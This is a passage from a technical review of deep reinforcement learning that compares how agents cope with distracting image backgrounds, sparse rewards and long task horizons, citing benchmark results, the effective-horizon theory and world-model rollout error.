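| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 |
| TIA | 774 | 549 | 200 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 |
| PSP | 712 | 409 | 383 |

DreamerPro scores highest of the agents on the plain background and lowest with the video. TIA scores highest with the video but only about a third as much as DrQ-v2 with the grids. Denoised MDP beats DrQ-v2 with the video but fails almost completely with the grids, whose colours depend on the agent's actions and so look controllable.

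Even the order of difficulty depends on the agent. The grids were easier than the video for DrQ-v2 but harder for the five agents with world models, though only slightly for PSP. An environment therefore doesn't have a fixed level of distraction that researchers could measure once and apply to every method. The evidence is thin, however, because on hopper stand DrQ-v2 did far better with the video (781) than with the grids (210), the reverse of its cheetah results, and its scores with the grids varied greatly between runs.

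As a control, Hutson and colleagues showed DreamerV3 the same grids in random order, and it learned to make the cheetah run, so the clutter itself was not the main problem. When DreamerV3 could predict the grids, its world model reconstructed them well but blurred the cheetah, sometimes drawing the background over it.

PSP changes which pixels DreamerV3 tries hardest to redraw. It calculates how strongly the policy's action $a$, summed over its components, depends on each pixel. Then it averages this over the object $G_i$ to which pixel $i$ belongs, using a pretrained segmentation model to outline the objects:

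$$W_i=\frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{j\in G_i}\left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

After rescaling, these weights multiply the reconstruction error. A tenth of the total weight is spread evenly so that the agent doesn't neglect whatever its early, poor policy ignores. A separate part of the training discourages the encoder from storing the previous action, which the world model already receives.

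That last part may account for much of the improvement. Without any pixel weighting, it raised DreamerV3's score with the grids from 158 to 324, compared with 383 for the full method. Weighting single pixels without the other two parts gave a score of 379 with the grids, but lowered the score on the plain background from 521 to 418.

The hopper results also provide some evidence about distractors that resemble the target. With the greyscale video, PSP scored 418 using its usual segmentation model and 187 using a small, fast version of a newer one. Hutson and colleagues suggest that the small model failed to outline the platform against a film in similar shades of grey. The large version of the newer model scored 465. If they are right, making a background video greyscale can make it look more like part of the scene, so it isn't simply a milder distraction than a colour video.

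### Copying an expert through a distracting image

All of the agents so far had to discover good actions. Ortiz and colleagues took that difficulty away. They trained agents on state vectors, recorded a million steps of behaviour for each task and skill level, and rendered the recordings with and without distractors. A new network then learned by behavioural cloning, which means that it learned to copy the recorded action from the image. Each image came with an action to copy, and no bootstrapped targets were involved. These are the scores after copying an expert:

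| Task | State vector | Plain images | Static distractors | Dynamic distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 960 | 948 | 932 | 913 |
| Cheetah run | 890 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| Humanoid walk | 780 | 587 | 103 | 82 |

The distractors combine new backgrounds, camera positions and body colours. They hardly affect the walker, but the cheetah loses more than 60% of its score and the humanoid can barely walk. Ortiz and colleagues call the gap between states and plain images minimal, which is true of the walker and the cheetah, but the humanoid loses a quarter of its score with plain images. A weak reward signal can't explain these gaps, because cloning doesn't use the reward.

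The data do explain part of them. When the network copied a mediocre cheetah instead of an expert, it scored 460 with plain images and 417 with dynamic distractors, compared with 329 for the network that copied the expert under the same distractors. The humanoid showed the same reversal, with 238 for the network that copied a mediocre humanoid and 82 for the one that copied an expert. Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to coverage. An expert rarely stumbles, so its recordings contain few examples of recovery, and a network that misreads one image can end up in a pose it has never encountered. The damage a distractor does can therefore depend on what else the agent has experienced.

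Ortiz and colleagues also pretrained encoders with several auxiliary losses, froze them, and then cloned the expert. On the walker, reconstruction scored 932 with plain images but only 294 with dynamic distractors. Inverse dynamics scored 947 with plain images and 883 with distractors, about as good as training the whole network by cloning. When they trained decoders on the frozen encoders, the reconstruction encoder was best at redrawing the image and poor at recovering the state, and the inverse dynamics encoder showed the opposite pattern.

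### Why the winner changes

Reconstruction illustrates how the kind of distractor can reverse a ranking. In the toy image, the film's overall brightness is stored instead of the joint's angle because storing it lowers the squared error about ten times as much. If the background pixels instead flicker independently, with the same variance, storing one of them lowers the error by only 0.09, because it provides no information about the others. Storing the angle still lowers the error by 0.9, ten times as much as storing any single background pixel.

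When the representation is short, reconstruction should therefore cope better with noise than with a film. This fits DreamerV3's recovery when the grids appeared in random order. Luo and colleagues found noise hardest, but this doesn't conflict with that explanation because none of their seven methods reconstructs the image. The grids aren't exactly like noise, though. They consist of solid squares about four pixels wide, which probably hide a robot less thoroughly than noise in every pixel.

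Other losses have different weaknesses. Contrastive learning would have trouble with noise, since a shifted copy of an image contains the same noise pattern and the encoder could match the two copies by that pattern alone. Inverse dynamics would have the same trouble with action-driven grids as with a shadow. A loss based on reward can ignore all three kinds of background, as long as the agent receives informative rewards. Each loss discards features with a certain property, such as being unpredictable, uncontrollable or irrelevant to reward, and it fails when a distractor lacks that property.

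### Why studies of the same algorithm disagree

Some results disagree because papers use the same label for different distractors. Luo and colleagues note that several papers show colour backgrounds in their figures but used greyscale ones in their experiments. They also mention that an earlier study of Atari games found natural videos harder than noise, whereas they found noise harder.

Other differences between published scores have nothing to do with the distractors. Stone and colleagues report 265 for SAC without crops on six tasks with plain backgrounds. Luo and colleagues' SAC scores under the same conditions average 756, but their agents trained for four times as many steps, which could explain most of the difference. Comparing either baseline with a new method trained for the other number of steps would give a meaningless result.

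A single layer can also change a ranking. Layer normalisation rescales each representation $h$ so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then applies a learned scale $\alpha$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)=\alpha\odot\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(h)+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation to the encoder on six tasks where the agent received the state vector plus 32 entries of strong noise. DeepMDP's average score rose from 364 to 790, and SAC's from 435 to 546. SimSR, which already normalises its representation in another way, stayed at about 775. The layer therefore moved DeepMDP from last of the three to roughly level with SimSR. For images, Luo and colleagues report only that removing the layer caused a substantial drop for every method. Pixel encoders often include it by default, following SAC-AE, so a paper may not list it among the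 reasons its method works.

RAP leads on the image tasks, but calling it a metric-learning method may also mislead. Luo and colleagues kept its published settings, which give part of its distance formula a weight of one millionth. They say this almost disables metric learning. RAP also has a lower learning rate and a representation of 100 entries instead of 50. Its high scores are therefore poor evidence that metrics help.

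Self-prediction has perhaps the most contradictory record. It was the best single loss for removing noise in the isolated encoders of Luo and colleagues, yet when Ortiz and colleagues pretrained an encoder with it and cloned the expert walker, the score was 59 with plain images, compared with 948 for cloning alone. The two studies used different inputs and measured different things. The denoising factor is higher when an encoder ignores the background, whereas walking requires the encoder to keep the pose. In the decoder tests of Ortiz and colleagues, the self-prediction encoder was the worst at recovering the robot's state. DeepMDP avoids this by also training the encoder with the critic's loss and reward prediction, so a result for self-prediction depends on which other losses train the encoder.

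## Reward density as a benchmark property

An agent trained with a reward-based loss can learn to ignore a distracting background, but only from the rewards it receives. Reward density depends on what the agent does as well as on the task, though researchers usually label a task "dense" or "sparse" as if this were a fixed property like image size.

Call a reward informative if it differs from the task's default reward $r_0$, which the agent gets when nothing of note happens. The default is usually 0. In a task that charges the agent one point per step it is −1, and those rewards carry no information although none of them is zero. The reward density of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps is the expected share of informative rewards:

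$$\rho_T(\pi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr_\pi(r_t\neq r_0)$$

In Pong, a player earns 1 for every ball won and −1 for every ball lost. A random player loses nearly every ball, so almost all of its informative rewards are penalties. Removing the penalties reduces its reward density almost to zero but doesn't change the rewards of a player that wins every ball.

### A corridor with two reward schemes

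In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of 51 cells, numbered 0 to 50. It starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step, staying where it is if it hits the wall. When it reaches cell 50, the episode ends and it starts again. One reward scheme gives $k/50$ for every step that ends in cell $k$, and another gives 1 for reaching cell 50 and 0 otherwise.

An agent that moves at random needs $50\times51=2{,}550$ steps on average to reach the goal. One that walks straight there needs 50. In their first 1,000 steps, they receive this many informative rewards:

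| Scheme | Random agent | Agent that walks straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step | About 950 | 1,000 |
| Reward at the goal only | None in 78% of runs, usually one in the rest | 20 |

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) illustrates the same weakness of random moves with an example where the agent learns something useful only after moving right many times in a row.

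 In the corridor too, most of the difficulty lies in getting far enough for the first time.

Even a run that reaches the goal by chance gives the encoder little to learn from. If the replay buffer holds one goal transition among 1,000, roughly a quarter of random batches of 256 contain it. In the other batches, a network that always predicts a reward of 0 makes no error.

### When every reward is zero

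Before the first reward arrives, reward prediction and bisimulation both accept a constant representation. So does the critic, since a value of 0 everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out how a representation gets there. They modelled an agent that makes a very large number of value predictions from shared features, with fixed random output weights. If every reward is zero, the features follow

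$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}=-(I-\gamma P)\,\Phi$$

where $\Phi$ has one row of features per state and $P$ contains the transition probabilities under the current policy. A pattern across states that $P$ multiplies by $\lambda$ decays at the rate $1-\gamma\lambda$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a feature with the same value in every state has $\lambda=1$ and decays at a rate of 0.01. In a long corridor with random moves, a pattern that repeats every six cells has $\lambda=0.5$ and decays at 0.505. After 10 units of time, 90% of the first remains and only 0.6% of the second. The features therefore lose the fine distinctions between nearby states long before they reach zero.

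This collapse depends on the many fixed outputs. An agent with a single trainable output can also predict zero by shrinking that output's weights, after which the features change little. Zero reward can therefore cause the representation to collapse, but does not always do so.

### Capacity loss on Atari

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) looked for this damage in real agents. Their "capacity loss" is essentially plasticity loss. To measure it, they saved Atari agents at intervals during training and trained each saved network for a fixed number of updates to imitate a new, randomly initialised network. Networks saved later did modestly worse at this in most games, including some with dense rewards.

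Their second measure, feature rank, shows a clearer difference between sparse and dense games. They collect the outputs of the last hidden layer for $n$ stored states in a matrix $\Phi_n$ and count its sizeable singular values:

$$\mathrm{rank}_\varepsilon=\#\{\sigma\in\mathrm{SVD}(\Phi_n/\sqrt n):\sigma>\varepsilon\},\qquad \varepsilon=0.01$$

A low rank means that the final layer can't easily give different values to different states. In the games examined closely, with three seeds each, the rank declined consistently only where rewards were sparse. It collapsed most in QR-DQN, which predicts many points of the return distribution through separate outputs and so comes closest to the theoretical model. The contrast between sparse and dense rewards is less clear across all 57 games, since the rank of Rainbow agents fell after the first 10 million frames in most of them. The rank is also measured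 at a layer after the encoder, so it is only indirect evidence of what the encoder keeps.

In games where Rainbow plays worse than humans, agents with a low rank scored less than half as much as the human reference player, and those with a high rank tended to do better. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently high rank appears necessary for progress. The causation could also run the other way, because an agent that never finds a reward will have both a low score and features that shrink. One unlucky run on Pong without penalties is stronger evidence, because the agent learned the game only after its representation had recovered from a collapse.

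To prevent collapse, they added ten outputs $g_i$ to the network and trained them to stay at 100 times their initial values:

$$L_{\text{InFeR}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(g_i(x;\theta)-100\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\Big]$$

The largest gains came in games where Rainbow did badly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and return to a door just to leave the first room. A double DQN agent, which explores only by taking occasional random actions, scored zero throughout training. With the extra loss, the same agent overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million frames. Giving Rainbow fixed random features didn't help, so the loss must work by changing how the earlier layers learn.

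The same loss slowed learning in games such as Asteroids and James Bond. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the disadvantage, and sometimes reversed it, which suggests that preserving the old features had left the network too little capacity for new ones.

### Learning without rewards

Another remedy is to use artificial rewards. In Lyle and Rowland's version, the agent also predicts the returns for many random reward functions, called random cumulants. These add a constant source term to the equation above, so the features settle at a nonzero value even if the game gives no reward. *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) notes that such rewards tend to be much less sparse than the game's own. The method did well on Montezuma's Revenge and on Pong without penalties. Lyle and Rowland expected it to hurt performance in dense-reward games but saw improvements there too,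 although learning was unstable in Seaquest. The 2022 study, however, found that it hurt performance in complex dense-reward games, presumably because the random targets interfered with the real ones.

Observation prediction, where the agent predicts the next image, gets a full training signal from all 1,000 corridor steps, whatever their reward. It has the same drawback as reconstruction. *DeepMDP* (2019) reports that modelling Atari frames accurately forces the representation to encode information irrelevant to the task.

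Ni and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in different environments. On their 20 grid worlds, which give a reward only on completion, observation prediction gave the highest returns, self-prediction came second, and an agent that used neither did worst. In their distractor tests, where rewards were dense, self-prediction did better than observation prediction. Neither experiment combined rare rewards with distractors, so they don't show how the two effects compare.

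Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, found that whether self-prediction or observation prediction works better also depends on whether the critic's loss trains the encoder. In their theoretical model, which uses linear networks and a fixed policy, adding self-prediction to the critic's loss still allows a solution with exactly correct values. Adding observation prediction can rule out such a solution if the patterns that determine the reward aren't among those most useful for predicting the next observation. Without the critic's loss, observation prediction should generally learn better features than self-prediction.

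In tests with DQN on the five MinAtar games, using 30 seeds, self-prediction was a better auxiliary objective than observation prediction in three games. When the auxiliary loss alone trained the encoder, observation prediction was clearly better, and self-prediction failed to learn useful features in several games.

Seaquest, which has the sparsest rewards of the five games, was the exception. There, observation prediction worked much better alone than combined with the critic's loss, and about as well as self-prediction combined with that loss. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that features learned purely from transitions may help when rewards are rare. That fits the theory of collapse, but the evidence comes from one game, which also differs from the others in ways besides its rewards. Whether Seaquest counts as sparse also depends on the comparison, since Lyle and Rowland count the full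 Atari version among their dense games.

*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines the two objectives and reports that the combination beats either one alone on dog trot, humanoid walk and quadruped walk. However, these three tasks were chosen as examples of that result, and they don't test sparse rewards.

An auxiliary loss can also help on some tasks in a benchmark and harm on others. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) presents REPPO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience and includes a self-prediction loss. Removing this loss on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite changed average performance little, though the loss mattered more with 32,768 transitions per round of training than with 131,072. However, the loss was crucial in some environments and harmful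 in others.

They conjecture that it preserves information when the reward is uninformative and interferes when the reward is sufficient. They didn't measure reward density or sort the tasks by it, so the conjecture remains untested. REPPO's main networks also use ordinary linear layers, not image encoders.

### The Atari labels

The usual labels for Atari games come from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), by Bellemare and colleagues. They classed a game as easy to explore if occasional random actions were enough to find a high-scoring policy. They divided only the hard games by reward density, labelling ten as dense, including Ms Pac-Man, and seven as sparse: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

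Bellemare and colleagues call this a rough taxonomy, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) describes "sparse" and "dense" as qualitative descriptors. The table gives no numerical reward density for any game and does not label the easy games as sparse or dense. So when Tomar and colleagues compared its dense-reward games with a mostly easy group, the two groups differed in how hard the games are to explore, but not necessarily in how often they give rewards.

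How rare rewards are in Freeway depends on the agent. After 200 million training frames with sticky actions, DQN averaged 30.59 points, while A3C, an actor-critic agent, averaged 0.00. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, A3C reached 27.33.

The labels also don't show whether a reward leads the agent toward better play. Machado and colleagues explain that many simpler agents learn to stay still in Pitfall! because moving brings penalties before any positive reward. Those penalties are informative by the definition above, but they teach the agent to avoid the exploration it needs.

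### Finding a reward and learning from it

A score of zero can mean that the agent never found a reward or that it found rewards but couldn't learn from them. The first is an exploration failure, and a better encoder may not help. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows this failure in agents that played Freeway from the console's memory instead of images. Only 6 of 10 ordinary runs ever found a reward, but all 10 did when the agents received a bonus for surprising transitions.

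The opposite failure occurred in Bellemare and colleagues' 2016 work on Montezuma's Revenge. After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with an exploration bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for an agent without it. The agent with the bonus also mixed complete observed returns into its training targets. When they left those returns out, it still explored much more than the agent without a bonus, but its network couldn't maintain a good value estimate and performance soon deteriorated. Berseth (2025) points out in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent has to compress its experience into a deep model, so finding good experience is only part of the problem.

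Exploration bonuses don't reliably solve even the first part. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several bonuses, using Rainbow as the learning algorithm for all of them. They found that the bonuses didn't significantly improve performance on the seven sparse-reward games and sometimes reduced it on easier ones.

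Lyle and colleagues take their result on Montezuma's Revenge as evidence that poor scores in sparse games are partly a representation problem. This is plausible, since their agent had no special exploration method. But preserving the features also changes the value estimates and therefore the actions the agent tries, so better exploration could also explain the result. To help separate these explanations, researchers could count the rewards in each agent's replay buffer and train both networks on the same stored experience, so that neither benefits from having explored better.

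### Changing the density without changing the task

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide the agent, but these can make avoiding the goal the best policy, as they do in the corridor's first scheme. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 48 and 49 earns about 0.97 per step indefinitely, a discounted return of roughly 97 with $\gamma=0.99$, whereas stepping onto the goal earns 1 and ends the episode.

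Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with $\Phi=0$ where an episode ends, and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the original reward. Over an episode, the terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The discounted sum of the added rewards depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. For the corridor with a reward only at the goal, let the potential be minus the remaining distance divided by 50. From cell 10, a step to the right then gives a reward of about 0.028, and a step to the left gives about −0.012. Each of the first 1,000 random steps gives an informative reward, but pacing back and forth no longer gives a policy an advantage.

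Potential-based reward shaping is difficult from pixels because the designer needs to know the distance, which usually only a simulator provides, as it did for the crystal-alignment agent. A poor potential would leave the best policy unchanged but could still misdirect early exploration.

In a simulator, shaping allows a cleaner test of reward density than a comparison between games, because the images, physics and best policy stay the same. Removing the penalties from Pong comes close to this, but it changes the objective slightly, since winning 21–20 then counts as much as winning 21–0. But shaping also shortens the delay between an action and its reward, which confounds the test. Researchers could avoid changing the delay by starting from a dense task, giving each reward with probability $p$ and multiplying it by $1/p$. This would lower the density without changing the expected rewards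 or the best policy, although the rewards would also become noisier.

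## Task horizon as a benchmark property

Researchers use "horizon" for four different quantities, including the reward delay that shaping shortens. A lock with 20 switches shows how the four differ. At each step the agent pushes the next switch left or right, and only one direction is correct. It earns a reward of 1 for each correct push until its first mistake, and nothing afterwards.

The episode length is the number of steps before the task ends, which is 20 here. The discount horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly how many steps ahead the agent's objective extends, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. It is a property of the agent, because a researcher can change $\gamma$ without changing the lock. The reward delay is the time between an action and its reward, which is zero here. The lookahead is the number of decisions the agent must consider together to choose the right action. It is one here,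 because the agent immediately gets no reward for a wrong push.

Suppose the agent gets the same total reward, but only at the end of the episode. The delay for the first push rises to 19 steps, while the episode length and $\gamma$ stay the same. The lookahead the agent needs now depends on how it accounts for rewards that come after its plan ends. If it ignores them, it has to plan all 20 pushes, but if it can estimate the whole return, it still only has to compare left with right.

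### Action repeat

All four quantities depend on what counts as a step. A DeepMind Control Suite episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps. An agent that holds each action for eight steps makes 125 decisions per episode, while DrQ-v2, which holds each action for two, makes 500. If both use $\gamma=0.99$ per decision, the discount horizon covers 800 simulator steps for the first agent and 200 for DrQ-v2. A reward 400 simulator steps away then has a weight of 0.61 for the first agent and 0.13 for DrQ-v2. To discount at the same rate per simulator step as DrQ-v2, the first agent would need $\gamma=0.99^4\approx0.961$.

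Action repeat also changes exploration. In the 51-cell corridor, a random agent needs 2,550 steps on average to reach the goal. If it holds each move for five steps, it needs 110 decisions, or 550 steps. But it can then stop only at every fifth cell. *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli* (2024) describes the number of repeats as a setting that researchers have to tune for each environment, since a bad choice can make control unstable.

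Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, trained DQN on five Atari games and found that changing the number of repeated frames had a big impact on performance. Two papers that use different numbers of repeated frames can report results for the same game and the same total number of frames, but for different horizons.

### The effective horizon

An agent with $A$ actions and $T$ steps has $A^T$ possible action sequences. For the lock, that is $2^{20}$, or about a million. In the worst case, an agent has to try half of them for an even chance of finding the best one, which takes about 10.5 million steps. Deep reinforcement learning often does far better than this worst case. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tries to explain why.

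Their explanation starts from a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It assumes a deterministic environment, so that a fixed list of actions can be an optimal policy, and builds that list one action at a time:

1. At step $i$, GORP considers every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions. For each sequence it runs $m$ episodes, which begin with the actions it has already fixed, continue with the sequence, and end with random actions.
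2. It averages the total reward that each sequence earned from step $i$ to the end of the episode.
3. It fixes the first action of the best sequence, discards the rest of that sequence, and moves on to step $i+1$.

This takes $T^2A^km$ environment steps. Let $m_k$ be the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is

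$$H=\min_k H_k,\qquad H_k=k+\log_A m_k$$

and the number of steps GORP needs is $T^2A^H$. The effective horizon therefore replaces $T$ in the exponent of the worst case. It combines the depth of the exhaustive search with the number of random episodes needed to evaluate each branch.

For the original lock, $k=1$ and $m=1$ are enough. A correct push earns at least 1 even if every later push is random, while a wrong push earns 0. Moving the rewards to the end doesn't change the totals, so GORP makes the same choices. If the lock gives a reward only for a perfect sequence, random pushes almost never reveal whether the first one was right, because even after a correct first push they succeed only once in 524,288 episodes on average.

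| Reward | Effective horizon | Steps GORP needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each correct push | 1 | 800 |
| The same total, paid at the end | 1 | 800 |
| 1 for a perfect sequence only | Close to 20 | Hundreds of millions |

All three locks have the same episode length, and the last two have the same delay. Neither quantity shows how hard a lock is to open.

### Evidence from 155 environments

To test the idea on real benchmarks, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 67 Atari environments, 55 Procgen environments and 33 environments from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. For each one they listed every reachable state, transition and reward, which let them calculate exact values. Some environments have tens of millions of states.

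They first asked in how many environments GORP could succeed with $k=1$ given enough random episodes. This requires that the action with the highest value under random play is also the best action for a perfect player. They then trained PPO for five million steps in each environment, using images for Atari and Procgen:

| Is the best action under random play optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO didn't |
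|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and in 29% of those without it. The association is strong, but PPO failed in 24 environments that have the property, so the property isn't sufficient for success. The perfect-sequence lock also has it, because only the correct push has any chance of leading to a reward, but random play would need an enormous number of episodes to identify that push.

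The effective horizon takes that number into account. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with earlier formulas for the number of steps an agent needs. One counts how long random play takes to try every action in every state. Another assumes systematic exploration, and a third uses a planning window and ignores all rewards beyond it. For PPO, the results were:

| Formula based on | Rank correlation with PPO's steps | Typical error, as a factor | Accuracy in predicting success |
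|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Random coverage | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Systematic exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

PPO solved 95 of the 155 environments, so always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time. Predictions based on the effective horizon were right 86% of the time. They were equally accurate for DQN, but their advantage was smaller there because random coverage and the planning window both reached 85%.

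The evidence is weaker for changes to the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with shaped rewards and argue that the effective horizon accurately captures how shaping affects learning speed. Its predictions correlated with the actual changes better than the planning window's did for PPO (0.48 against 0.20), but worse for DQN (0.35 against 0.70). For PPO, the effective horizon's typical prediction was also off by a factor of 2.4, while predicting no change would have been off by a factor of only 1.3.

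BRIDGE also shows that episode length is a poor guide to how much lookahead a task needs. It includes versions of Freeway that end after different numbers of decisions. The upper bound on the effective horizon is 4.3 for 10 decisions, 8.1 for 50 and 9.1 for 70, then rises to 55.4 for 100 and falls to 30.3 for 200. For the 50-decision version, the bound implies about 18 million steps, compared with around $10^{25}$ in the worst case. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

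BRIDGE's tasks are short, with episodes of 10 to 200 decisions. In most of its Atari tasks, the agent holds each action for 30 frames, or half a second, instead of the usual four. Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't calculate the effective horizon for full-length games, so they ran GORP on deterministic versions of seven Atari games. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more.

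GORP learns a list of actions without using the images, so its effective horizon would be the same if the images were blank. In Pong limited to 30 decisions, the formula gives roughly five billion steps and GORP needed more than 80 million, but PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that PPO and DQN learned once how to hit the ball and reused the skill, whereas GORP had to learn each return separately. An agent can reuse the skill only if its encoder recognises that different images call for the same action. This fits the finding that the effective horizon and the other hardness measures in Pharos explained regret less well with images than with vectors.

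### Environments with randomness

A fixed list of actions fails when the same action can have different results. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces GORP's averages with a neural network. Its algorithm, SQIRL, collects episodes of random play and trains the network to predict the return from each state and action. It then updates those predictions $k-1$ times with the Bellman equation to look further ahead.

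The researchers added sticky actions, which repeat the previous action with 25% probability, to all 155 environments. PPO solved 96 of them, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. This suggests that limited lookahead from random play still explains much of what deep agents achieve. However, the researchers tuned SQIRL's $k$ and $m$ separately for each environment.

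Generalisation now enters the theory. The bound on the number of steps SQIRL needs includes the factor

$$\alpha^{2(k-1)}$$

where $\alpha\ge1$ measures how much an error in the predicted values can grow when the network learns from them at the previous step. If $\alpha=1.5$, this factor is 1 for $k=1$ and about 26 for $k=5$. With images as input, $\alpha$ should depend partly on the encoder, so a poor encoder could matter more in tasks that need deeper lookahead. But this is an upper bound, and in some simple settings $\alpha$ is 1 and the factor disappears.

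### Other measures based on random policies

The effective horizon needs a complete list of states, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. Researchers have proposed cheaper measures for such tasks. Policy information capacity (PIC) uses many untrained networks with random weights $\Theta$ and measures how much the weights reveal about the return $R$:

$$I(R;\Theta)=\mathcal H(R)-\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathcal H(R\mid\Theta=\theta)\big]$$

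Here $\mathcal H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the choice of weights hardly affects the return, PIC is near zero and the task counts as hard. A related measure, POIC, replaces the return with a variable that indicates whether the agent behaved optimally.

In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) tested PIC and POIC on simulated arms that reach for a target. An arm with two joints is harder to control than an arm with one, and SAC's learning curves confirmed this. With dense rewards, however, PIC ranked the two-joint arm as the easiest of three. POIC rated the two-joint task as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, although SAC couldn't solve the sparse version without extra help.

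Nkhumise and colleagues blame the use of random networks, which rarely include good policies and never learn. The way they estimated PIC may also be at fault. They sorted returns into 100,000 bins but ran only 500 episodes per network. With natural logarithms, the estimated entropy for one network can't exceed $\ln500\approx6.2$, while the entropy for all networks together can reach 11.5. The estimated PIC could therefore be large even if the weights had no effect. Sparse returns avoid most of this problem because they take at most 51 values, and with sparse rewards PIC ranked the three arms correctly.

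Neither measure is the effective horizon, which Nkhumise and colleagues didn't test. Part of their criticism also doesn't apply to GORP, because it fixes good actions as it goes and explores from wherever they lead. But it still relies on random play to evaluate everything after that, so it has the same difficulty when only a long, precise sequence of actions earns a reward.

### Errors that build up in a world model

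One way in which the horizon could affect the choice of representation is through imagined rollouts, in which a world model predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions. An error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the model adds in a single step, and let $L$ be the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two representations. After $n$ steps the error $e_n$ satisfies

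$$e_n\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1})$$

In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), the error stays bounded if $L<1$, grows at most linearly if $L=1$, and can grow geometrically if $L>1$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound after 50 steps is just under 0.1 for $L=0.9$, 0.5 for $L=1$ and 11.6 for $L=1.1$.

The encoder affects both numbers. If it encodes a street scene that the model can't predict, $\varepsilon$ rises at every step. A planner can make this worse by choosing actions whose predicted reward is high only because the model is wrong, a problem that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes as hard to eliminate. Predicting compact representations instead of pixels can help. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), a model of this kind for flying quadrotors accumulated less error over long rollouts than the baseline.

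A longer rollout contains more error but also more information about distant rewards, and which matters more depends on the model and the task. *VIGOR* (2026) tested planning 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead on two image-based tasks. Longer plans slowed learning, but the final returns were similar. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer rollouts improved robot policies within the range it tested, possibly because more of them reached success and so produced a reward. For agents that learn from recorded data, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports a score of 24.4 with 3-step rollouts and 40.6 with 256-step rollouts on a dataset of random cheetah behaviour.

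The model's training objective seems to matter more as rollouts get longer. In *DRILL*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained video world models for robots to produce useful policy updates instead of accurate pixels. Their model's error on the next frame was 17% higher than that of a model trained on pixel error, but the resulting policies succeeded 13.1 percentage points more often. This advantage grew with rollout length, but the ranking of the two models stayed the same. Rollout length is also a setting of the method, and the tasks themselves didn't require the robot to look any further ahead.

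### Details that become useful much later

A long reward delay can also weaken the signal that trains the encoder. Suppose an agent sees a key, and picking it up earns a reward of 1 after 300 decisions. With $\gamma=0.99$, the key changes the value of the current state by only $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. Early in training, random errors in the critic's targets can easily exceed this. If the agent held each action four times as long, the delay would be 75 decisions and the key would change the value by about 0.47.

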